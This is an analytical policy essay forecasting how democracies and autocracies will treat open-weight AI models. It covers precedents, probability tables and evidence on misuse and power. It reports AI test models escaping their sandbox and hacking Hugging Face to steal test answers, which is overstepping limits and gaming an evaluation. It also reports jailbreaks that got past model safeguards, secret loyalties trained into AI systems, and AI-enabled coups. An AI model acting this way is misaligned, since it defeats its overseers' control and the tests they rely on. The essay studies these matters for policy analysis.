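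State capacity explains much of a government's choice of tools. Egypt had no filter in 2011 and cut off nearly everyone's internet access, while China could delete posts and leave the network running. Capacity also matters if, as Gohdes argues, a working network helps the state find its opponents, because only a government with good surveillance gains much from leaving the network on. Foreign rivalry explains why the United States, which seldom restricts information at home, controlled encryption, chips and TikTok. Economic interest has loosened controls in both democracies and authoritarian states.

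In *Shutting It Down*, a student thesis, Muthayan finds in a regression that less democracy and less economic development each make a shutdown significantly more likely. Regime type therefore explains some of the difference that poverty does not, although the result covers only one kind of control and there are large exceptions, such as India.

The clearer difference is in who can reverse a measure. Elected governments attempt many of the controls that autocrats do, but more people can stop them. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rule in 2012. China, where no court could do that against the party's wishes, extended its own rule nationwide in 2017. American encryption policy faced court challenges, opposition in the House of Representatives and public lobbying by companies. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and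 Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries rated free by Freedom House, an American advocacy group, which suggests that few people have such protection.

### Which cases people remember

Failed controls leave more records than quiet successes, so the known cases can badly mislead. Suppose that states tried 100 controls and 60 worked (the numbers are invented). If later writers recorded 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they would know of 32 failures and 6 successes, and would conclude that controls nearly always fail. The history of encryption would be missing its most successful case if Crypto AG's rigged machines had stayed secret.

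Technologies that a state never allowed to exist are missing from the cases too. Around 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to fund a national computer network, and so never had to decide who could use one. Another bias runs in the opposite direction. Officials tend to try controls where they expect them to work, so the success rate of those controls would overstate how well officials could control a technology picked at random.

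Some of the best-known stories are doubtful. The table omits the Ottoman sultans because nobody has found the decrees by which they supposedly banned printing. The story that Soviet dissidents used photocopiers is also doubtful. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, mentions it in suggesting that the copier may be an inherently democratic machine, but Mikoyan knew of no such use at his institute, and the well-documented samizdat was mostly typed.

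These gaps weaken any claim about how often something happens. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) finds a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a technology, fear it, then regulate it, usually to the benefit of established firms. His examples include printing, magazines, elevators and video games. The cycle fits England and Venice quite well. But a list of scares that ended in bad laws can't show that scares usually end that way, since those that faded without a law are harder to find.

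*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, collects similar warnings from scholars of nuclear policy, who had only one nuclear age to learn from and could not rerun it with a different decision. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That defence suits people designing policy, but someone forecasting what states will do needs the two cases to be more alike, at least in what moves officials to act.

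### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies that governments have tried to govern since the Second World War. His main criteria are these, where "dual use" means that a technology has both civilian and military uses:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
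| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
| Physical assets that a state can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for open-weight models. Inspectors can count and guard uranium and detect a bomb test, but a state that loses a secret can't get it back, and a rival may discover it independently. Vermeer therefore considers controls on non-physical assets often necessary but seldom sufficient. He advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, citing encryption as the cautionary example.

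He then matches AI to the four precedents under three sets of conditions. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets, something like nuclear inspection could work. If it poses little risk, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the approach biologists took to genetic engineering. In the 1970s they voluntarily paused certain experiments until a conference of about 140 people at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safeguards.

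In late 2026, an AI model can move from the first of these categories to the third when a company trains it on thousands of scarce chips and publishes the weights, and other people compress it to run on ordinary machines. Nuclear-style control could reach only the early stage. Asilomar is an optimistic model for the later stages, because it depended on a small profession with shared views about the danger. Three companies could agree to pause codebreaking research at the NSA's request. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. The makers of those models have no comparable way to reach an agreement.

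### How AI departs from the earlier media

**AI acts as well as informs.** A book changes the world only through its readers, but an AI agent can break into a server itself, as OpenAI's escaped models did at Hugging Face. This makes governments more likely to try to control AI, because those that would never ban a pamphlet routinely regulate dangerous machines. AI's ability to act also weakens the free-speech argument that helped Bernstein. The model itself is no easier to control, but officials can also work to secure its potential targets, since the owner of a vulnerable server can repair it without knowing who has which model.

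**The leading models need scarce compute.** People can read a book without a printing press, but they need a computer every time they use a model. The largest models need expensive chips, which few countries have in large numbers. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries have public cloud sites with suitable chips. Leading models are therefore easier to control than books or encryption software, but mainly for the US and Chinese governments. Most other governments find them harder to control because the chips, developers and hosting firms are all abroad.

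Chips are a worse chokepoint than uranium. Hatz reports that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that publishing a finished model for others to copy has no nuclear equivalent. Chips are also smuggled. One network that US prosecutors broke up had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In the longer run, using the chokepoint encourages others to develop alternatives. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that when everyone depends on a capability that one state controls, even friendly states duplicate it, because they never fully trust that state's assurances. Experts who move abroad also take their knowledge with them.

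**Small models run on ordinary machines and keep improving.** Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If both gaps still held, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in January would reach a leading open model around May and a gaming computer between July and the following January. The gap for gaming computers may be longer in practice, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests.

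Control of use is therefore harder than the size of Kimi K3 suggests, and a policy aimed at chips mostly delays use rather than preventing it. Printing presses, by contrast, did not shrink to pocket size within a year. Gomes adds that people hide their use when a restriction leaves them no lawful alternative. In a 2025 survey that he cites, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That figure includes unproven suspicions, and the tools were public services rather than private models, but it suggests that even businesses will not comply fully with a ban.

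Developers can build censorship into an AI model itself, as Chinese companies do, and every unmodified copy used abroad will contain it. Soviet factories could leave wavebands out of a radio, but they could not make it alter the news. Zhang and Sastry count AI models as both hard and soft chokepoints for this reason. Building censorship into the model makes controlling ordinary users easier and more tempting because it requires no network filter, though determined users can retrain the model. Stanley describes a similar reversal with copying machines, some of which now mark each printout so that investigators can link it to a particular machine or even its operator.

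**States can use AI to enforce their controls.** A language model can do the reading that China's platforms had to leave to human censors. Chinese commercial sites carried roughly 80 billion posts a year in the early 2010s. If each post is 100 tokens (fragments of text) long and a small model reads a million tokens for ten cents, reading every post once would cost about $800,000 a year. The full cost would be higher because a censor would also want images, private messages and human checks, but labour would no longer limit how much could be read. This makes it easier to control what people use AI to publish, though it does little to help a state find a model on a private laptop that never connects to a network.

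**One user may be enough to cause the harm.** A censor who discourages nine people in ten may prevent a protest altogether, because a protest needs a crowd, but a cyberattack may need only one person. Suppose 20 people want to use an open model for a disastrous attack and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. A control that stopped half of them would reduce it to about 10 per cent. Partial control therefore helps, but it can't remove the danger entirely, as it can when it keeps a protest too small to go ahead.

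This difference makes it harder for governments to succeed and more likely that they will try strict measures. China and the Soviet Union could ignore the few people who got past their controls, which is the most reassuring precedent for a censor. The difference weakens that precedent, because a government that fears even one attacker can't ignore those few and so has more reason to search private computers.

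## Testable expectations for democracies and autocracies

No government is known to have searched private computers for open-weight models. There are only a few past cases to help forecast whether one will, and what governments will try first.

### Reference classes and analogies

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one that the frequency of an outcome among them gives a first estimate. That estimate depends heavily on how they define and count the cases. In the 23 months or so since DeepSeek's January 2025 release, the US government has not limited the publication or private use of any open-weight model. If a forecaster knows only that *n* periods have passed without an event, and considers every underlying rate equally likely, the chance of at least one event in the next *m* periods is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With months as the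 period, the chance of a US limit by the end of 2028, 25 months away, is 25/49, or 51 per cent. With years as the period, the same history gives 2/5, or 40 per cent.

Such counts leave out what moves officials to act, and analogies can help fill that gap. People often use analogies loosely, but Green and Armstrong (2004) propose a stricter procedure in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates how similar each is to the new situation, and matches each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of that situation. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast from these answers.

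Green and Armstrong (2007) tested structured analogies on decisions in eight conflicts. Experts were right 32 per cent of the time without the method, little better than chance, and 46 per cent of the time with it. Accuracy was 60 per cent among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more to begin with, so the extra analogies may not explain the improvement. The experts also had to predict only what would be decided, not when.

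### A worked example

In six of the eight cases compared earlier, the state's first measure targeted a trade or a company. The exceptions are the Soviet bloc, which jammed the signal, and US encryption, where officials first pressured individual researchers.

Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability. If *k* of *n* cases show a pattern, the chance that the next one will is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so six of eight cases give 7/10. The rule assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing any cases the forecaster considers every underlying rate *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After six successes and two failures, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to *p*⁶(1 − *p*)². The mean of that distribution is 0.7, and 95 per cent of it lies between about 0.40 and 0.93.

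Small changes in the count matter, and a stricter forecaster would not count the Catholic indexes as a fit because they forbade people to read books as well as to print them. The cases also influenced each other. For example, American officials discussing model weights in 2025 were using export rules that their predecessors had applied to encryption. If the eight cases contain only as much information as four independent ones, the interval becomes much wider.

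| How the cases are counted | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six of eight fit | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.93 |
| Five of eight fit, without the indexes | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.86 |
| Eight cases worth only four, of which three fit | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.95 |

The rule assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones, so none of these intervals accounts for the possibility that AI is a different kind of case.

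### Eight expectations

The probabilities below are the author's judgement as of December 5, 2026. In the table, a "limit" is a new binding rule against publishing, hosting or using a general-purpose open-weight model outside government. Chip controls, disclosure duties and bans on sexual images do not count. A forecast that begins with "if" lapses when its condition is not met.

| | Expectation | Deadline | Probability | What would count against it |
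|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the United States or the EU adopts a limit, the first one binds developers, hosts, cloud companies or other businesses and does not punish private users | End of 2028 | 90% | A first limit that penalises private possession or use |
| 2 | Congress bars the Defense Department or all federal agencies from using models by at least three named Chinese developers | End of 2027 | 80% | No such law |
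| 3 | If the United States adopts a limit, someone challenges it in federal court within 90 days | End of 2028 | 85% | No lawsuit in that time |
| 4 | China's final export rules require registration or a licence for new leading open models, and a Chinese company publishes one under those rules | End of 2027 | 75% | Rules that leave out open releases, or no such release |
| 5 | From 2027, more autocracies other than China block a foreign chatbot nationwide for at least a week than require permission to publish weights | End of 2028 | 70% | No blocks, or at least as many licensing rules |
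| 6 | If the United States, China or an EU country blames an open model for an attack on its territory that kills ten people or costs $1 billion, it or the EU adopts a limit within six months | Attack by mid-2028 | 60% | Six months without a limit |
| 7 | No G20 government orders the general public to delete copies of a general-purpose model that its developer published lawfully | End of 2028 | 95% | One such order |
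| 8 | If the United States adopts a limit, the first one covers Chinese models but not equally capable American ones | End of 2028 | 75% | A first limit that also covers American models |

States have usually pursued private users only when they had no easier target, as with Romania's typewriters and Iran's Starlink dishes. Hosting sites and cloud companies are easier targets. Even in the PGP case, American officials investigated the program's author, not its users. An order to delete copies already in circulation would be nearly unenforceable. The remaining 5 per cent allows for governments that pass unenforceable laws after a disaster.

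Restrictions on procurement are the easiest for Congress to impose because they govern only what the state buys. According to Zhou, the China FIREWALL Act would give the White House budget office 60 days to write the rules, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Such exceptions make a bill easier to pass, but this one could still fail because of timing or a dispute over something else in the defence bill.

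A limit on private companies would meet more resistance. Bernstein sued over encryption, and TikTok fought its ban as far as the Supreme Court. Vagle considers the constitutional status of model weights unsettled, which gives both sides a reason to go to court. Even some companies that compete with open models oppose a ban. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not support a ban on Chinese models. If the government pressured companies privately, however, there might be no lawsuit, because there would be no order to challenge.

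China has the regulators, domestic platforms and legal draft to license its own developers, but it also has a lot to lose by stopping them. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to wider use. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Most other autocracies have no leading developer to license, but they can order telecom companies to block a website, as they have often done with social media. The probability is only 70 per cent mainly because the Gulf states publish models themselves.

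Foreign models have fewer domestic defenders, but a US rule based on danger instead of origin would cover American open models too. The Atlantic Council supports a version of this principle, arguing that federal law should treat different types of technology even-handedly. An attack that used an American open model would also make a rule aimed only at China hard to defend.

Soviet jamming in 1968 and 1980 and the Russian shutdowns of 2025 followed visible threats, but states do not always respond to a threat with a general restriction. The estimate is no higher than 60 per cent because a government might, for example, prosecute the attackers or pay for better defences instead.

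Several of the forecasts depend on the US imposing a limit, and these numbers also imply a probability for that. Suppose the chance of a large enough attack in the United States by mid-2028 is 30 per cent. If the chance of a US limit is 60 per cent after such an attack and 30 per cent without one, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 39 per cent. That is close to the 40 per cent from counting in years. For the shorter period to the end of 2027, about 20 per cent seems reasonable.

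A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, because an 80 per cent forecast should fail one time in five. The Brier score assesses a whole set of forecasts by averaging the squared difference between each probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. If all eight forecasts resolved and their probabilities were correct, the expected score would be about 0.16. A score well above 0.25 would suggest that the historical patterns were misleading.

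### How the expectations fit events since 2023

Governments have so far left private users of general-purpose models alone. China's 2023 rules apply to public services, the EU's duties mostly apply to developers, and US chip rules apply to exporters and data centres. No major government has tried to recall a published model.

The evidence is less clear on foreign models. The pending bills on federal purchasing name Chinese developers. In November 2026, three people told Reuters that the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. Officials had not proposed the same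 requirement for companies using American models. Yet the harshest US action of the year made Anthropic withdraw two American models. Those models were closed, so the action does not contradict the forecast about open models, but it would have contradicted a broader forecast that states restrict foreign AI first.

Blocks on chatbots do not fit the forecast about weaker autocracies well. Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia all have elected governments, and each restricted a foreign chatbot. A Turkish court blocked only some of Grok's posts. Whether a country has a leading AI developer may explain its government's preference for blocking better than whether it is an autocracy.

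Incidents have had mixed effects. After OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the government did not restrict open models, but it had little reason to, since the models at fault were not public. The White House was then finishing its framework for voluntary model reviews. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported on August 5, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework would exempt open models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), officials finalised the framework that month but did not publish it.

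A scandal over chips had a faster result. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls November's chip rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The rule covered data centres that serve Chinese companies and added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes that observers had generally expected some of these changes but not others, so the scandal may have sped up existing plans as well as prompting new ones.

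The forecast about lawsuits remains almost untested, because the United States has not limited open models. The nearest case is a dispute over contract terms, in which the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Mantic Monday*, an article on prediction markets, expected the company to win on appeal and put the chance that the label would stick at 28 per cent. But companies do not always resist first. Anthropic switched its models off when it received the June directive.

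All of this is weak evidence for the expectations, because the author wrote them already knowing the events. China's October draft, for example, is both a reason for the forecast about Chinese licensing and an event that appears to confirm it. Suppose someone who knows the outcome has a 95 per cent chance of finding a fit if the pattern is real and an 85 per cent chance if it is not. Finding one would then raise an initial confidence of 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. If the same person had made the forecast beforehand, with an 80 per cent chance of it coming true if the pattern was real and 40 per cent if it was not, success would raise confidence from 50 to 67 per cent.

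### What other forecasters expected

Forecasts with deadlines are a fairer test, and those about AI restrictions have a mixed record. Around the end of 2024, about a dozen users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 89 per cent chance that the United States would restrict the transfer of trained models to some foreign entities before 2026 (*Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*). The forecast looked correct weeks later, when the Commerce Department issued its rule on closed model weights. But the government withdrew the rule before most companies had to comply, so it is debatable whether the forecast came true.

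A related forecast was right for the period it covered but would have been a poor guide to the next one. In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?* (2023), 26 forecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that the US would restrict some entities' access through an API, the connection software uses to reach a hosted model. They gave a 0.1 per cent chance to a restriction on everyone outside the United States, with some local licensing. Less than six months after the deadline, the June directive required a licence for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models.

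The wording of a forecasting question can also exclude the event that matters most. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls aimed at the most advanced AI, but only if they applied broadly and not just to one entity. The June directive went to a single company, so it apparently would not have counted.

Few published forecasts deal with open models directly. On July 15, 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 17 per cent chance that the US government would ban the public from getting or using an open model by the end of the year. According to Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?*, a page that tracks the market, one temporary ban would count but a proposed law would not. At a constant rate, 17 per cent over five and a half months equals about a third over a full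 year. The author's estimate for 2027 is lower, partly because no ban followed Kimi K3. Traders had bet only about $260 on the question, so the price was little more than one or two people's opinion.

In early July, Polymarket traders gave a 22 per cent chance that the US government would remove public access to a major Chinese model in 2026 (Orrery, *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*). They gave a 44 per cent chance that it would remove access to another major model of any origin (Orrery, *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?*). In June, traders using play money on Manifold gave a 52 per cent chance of another export control directive against an American model (*Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, 2026). These traders had just watched Anthropic switch off two models and seem to have expected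 more withdrawals. They agree with the author that closed American models are easier to withdraw than open Chinese ones.

An older and smaller forecast supports the same conclusion. Ten people answering Metaculus' *Will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly than closed-source AI* gave a 25 per cent chance that a new US law would do this before 2028.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the government will leave open models alone until criminals use one for a damaging attack, and then "panic and ban" them. He thinks the public would much rather react to threats than prepare for them. He expects AI to make bioterrorism slightly more effective before making it vastly more effective, so a small attack would come first and serve as a warning. But he concedes that because bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing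 fast, there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible.

His account explains the government's restraint so far, but he treats a ban after a disaster as nearly certain, which seems too confident. Many American businesses would still depend on open models after an attack, and they would argue, as they did in July, that defenders need these models. Officials could also choose a narrower measure, such as a safety test for new releases.

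Readers who distrust these numbers could soon compare them with AI forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He lists conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another, among the remaining challenges. Half of the eight expectations are conditional, so AI forecasts may be less reliable for those.

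### The case for general toleration

Governments may go on tolerating open models. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States government adopts no limit on them before 2029. It did not ban Kimi K3, and by November it was considering a "name and shame" campaign instead of a restriction.

American companies also have a growing financial interest in open models. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, published its first open model in October 2026. The model has 501 billion parameters, according to Zhou. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicts that a major lab will return to publishing its most advanced models to win over the US administration.

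Chinese companies have kept publishing model weights too. A week after the October draft, Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that an independent index ranked the model above every American model except Claude Opus 5.5. If Beijing grants its licences automatically and Congress drops the procurement bills, toleration will have been a better forecast than most of those in the table.

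This forecast's weakness is that no open model has yet caused a disaster, so governments have not had to decide whether to tolerate one that has. American policy in 2024 was also conditional, since NTIA advised the government to act if the risks passed set thresholds. The EU already imposes duties on models with systemic risk and China has a registration rule, so neither fully tolerates open models.

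### The case for a joint US-Chinese restriction

The United States and China could also agree to stop publishing the most dangerous models. Together they have nearly all the leading developers and most of the computing power, so an agreement between them would cover most of the supply. Both worry about criminals and other non-state attackers, and both have drafted rules that use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. They set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026. China's proposed licences would give Beijing a legal means to keep its side of the agreement. As a precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while they were rivals.

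The bargain would be lopsided, though, because China gains more from open releases. American companies could keep selling access to closed models, while Chinese ones would lose an important way to win foreign users despite their shortage of chips. Webster thinks Beijing is still undecided, so an agreement is possible. But Congress is moving to tighten the chip controls that Beijing most resents. Neither government could easily check whether the other was secretly allowing a release through a third country.

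No published forecast appears to address such an agreement. The closest is Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?*, where traders gave a 16 per cent chance that the US would lift its controls on advanced chips or that major organisations from both countries would build a model together. Such cooperation could even increase the number of open models.

The author estimates a 5 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, both governments will publicly commit to withholding the weights of models above some level of capability. Separate restrictions in both countries within a few months of each other are more likely, perhaps 10 per cent, because each government could respond to the same attack without trusting the other. A joint statement naming open weights, or a shared test for dangerous abilities, would be a reason to raise the first estimate.

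## What state reactions imply for safety and the concentration of power

Whether governments should restrict open-weight models is a different question from whether they will. People who favour restriction mostly fear misuse, and their opponents mostly fear that a few officials and companies will gain too much power. A measure that reduces one of these dangers can make the other worse.

### Would restriction reduce misuse?

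The safety argument for restriction has three steps:

1. Some open models let people do serious harm that they could not do otherwise.
2. A developer that publishes a model cannot take it back or keep its safeguards in place.
3. A restriction would keep the model from enough of those people, for long enough, to prevent more harm than it causes.

The evidence that open models can do harm is strongest for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the open model Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step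 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

Zhipu's GLM 5.3 has since done better against real software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same spending.

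Safeguards did little to stop any of this. Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise and met no refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but government testers report similar weaknesses. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes overcoming DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

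Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, or to erase dangerous knowledge from a model before release. Özcan and colleagues think this work deserves more money, but report criticism that the methods either damage useful abilities or fail against determined users. For now, a government should assume that users can get a published model to do anything it is capable of.

The harm so far has been smaller than some people predicted. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM 5.3 was about as capable and little had visibly changed a month after its release. His argument was followed by "Black October", a rush of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his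 view but admits he is nervous about it. The rush is ambiguous evidence, since disclosures also rise when defenders search harder. In July, Linux developers disclosed 442 flaws in three days, and Uren says people had probably found them with AI tools.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the case for defenders

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype on a set of hacking tasks, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could fetch software through an intermediary program. The models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that program. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws,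 and took the answers from its database.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account of the attack. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the attacker collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. An AI-based alarm system detected the attack. After safeguards blocked the closed models, the company used GLM 5.2 for the analysis. This also kept the stolen credentials on the company's own computers during the analysis.

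The incident shows that keeping weights private does not make a model safe, since closed models carried out the attack. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open models, because OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, and earlier admission might have solved the problem. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack begins.

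Vetted access has also worked on a large scale. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That head start is short, since UK AISI measured open-weight models' lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM 5.3 at the upper end of the newer range, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

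Vetting tends to favour well-known organisations. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu defended releasing GLM 5.3 partly on the ground that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have such tools too. Kristian Stout makes a similar point about cost in Truth on the Market, arguing that nobody can protect billions of devices with subscriptions at $200 a month. Neither is neutral, since Zhipu wants users and Stout generally opposes restrictions, but a village clinic would probably still wait longer for approval than a bank.

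Whether a ban reduces harm therefore depends on how many attackers and how many defenders stop using AI because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers have an open model, and that each succeeds 10 per cent of the time against a target that uses AI for defence and 30 per cent against one that doesn't. A ban makes a quarter of the attackers give up the model, but many defenders obey it too.

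| Policy | Attackers left | Targets with AI defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | 80% | 14 |
| Ban | 75 | 40% | 16.5 |
| Ban, with closed models for most defenders | 75 | 70% | 12 |

The ban backfires in the second row and works in the third, so a government that wants to restrict open models for safety should first make sure defenders can get good closed models quickly.

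The case for restricting access is stronger in biology than in software. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the correction within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and deliver, so giving everyone the same model helps defenders less. Alexander notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero. That is reassuring about the typical attacker, but a median doesn't reflect the exceptional attacker, who poses the danger. CAISI (2026), the American testing institute, found that GLM 5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, but it did not test whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

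### Do open weights disperse power?

The company that runs a closed model decides who may use it and for what, and a government can give that company orders, as the US government did in June 2026. Without open models, everyone would depend on a few such companies and the officials who supervise them. Alexander describes the choice as one between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Stout warns that a ban on open models would give a few American companies a legally protected market, as Mary I's charter did for the Stationers' Company.

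The argument for open weights is sound about access. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, record its user's questions or raise its price, so a journalist in a hostile country, or a company that competes with its AI supplier, has good reason to want one. The further claim that open weights prevent a few organisations from dominating is much weaker.

One reason is that weights are hard to build on. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) contrasts them with open-source software. Apple could build its own operating system from public source code because the code contained everything it needed. Someone with only the weights of Meta's Llama 2 could adjust the model but not retrain it from scratch or change its basic design, so could not have produced a rival to Llama 3. Distillation has since weakened this argument because it does not require the original training data, though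 it still requires many chips.

Running models takes chips too. A small firm that rents eight B300s can run one copy of Kimi K3, while an organisation with 100,000 can run 12,500. Publishing the weights does not change that ratio. The larger organisation may also own the social network or app store through which the smaller one has to reach the public.

### Would wide access prevent an AI-enabled coup?

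*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, examines the extreme case. Anyone seizing power illegally has so far needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials have often stopped coups by refusing. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle by doing their work. The report identifies three ways a small group might exploit this, and open weights would affect each differently.

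A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. Wide access to open models would do little to prevent this, because a citizen with a chatbot cannot block an order the way a soldier can by refusing to fire. Rules that require military AI systems to obey the law rather than one person address this danger directly.

Someone could also train a secret loyalty into an AI system, so that it appears to serve its owner while serving someone else. Publishing the system's weights would let outsiders look for a secret loyalty, although they might not find it. Open weights would not help with a system that an army or a ministry keeps private.

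Finally, a few people might have sole access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design or strategic planning. Open models help most against this risk because they give many other people similar abilities, but they do so months later, and a coup can be over in days. Open models can also help the plotters, who can remove a model's refusals to plan a coup. The developer of a closed model can make it refuse and can watch for customers who try.

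Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. A legislature, the courts and competing companies could have access to the best closed models without anyone publishing the weights. Wide access to open models is therefore neither enough to prevent a coup nor the most direct protection against one. But a ban that left two or three approved companies answering to the executive would make it more likely that the executive had sole access, unless the law also gave those other institutions their own access.

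### How far would enforcement have to go?

A ban on companies can be enforced with little surveillance, but stopping every user takes a great deal. The best-known argument for accepting that much surveillance is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that would almost certainly devastate the civilization that invented it unless that civilization were governed very differently. The paper defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

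The kind of black ball relevant to open models is a cheap, easy means of mass destruction. Bostrom argues, roughly, that among billions of people a few would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. Punishment would not deter them, and a single success would be a catastrophe. The state would therefore have to stop every attempt beforehand, unless the invention could be withdrawn or made harmless by defences or changes in human motives. As an extreme illustration, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

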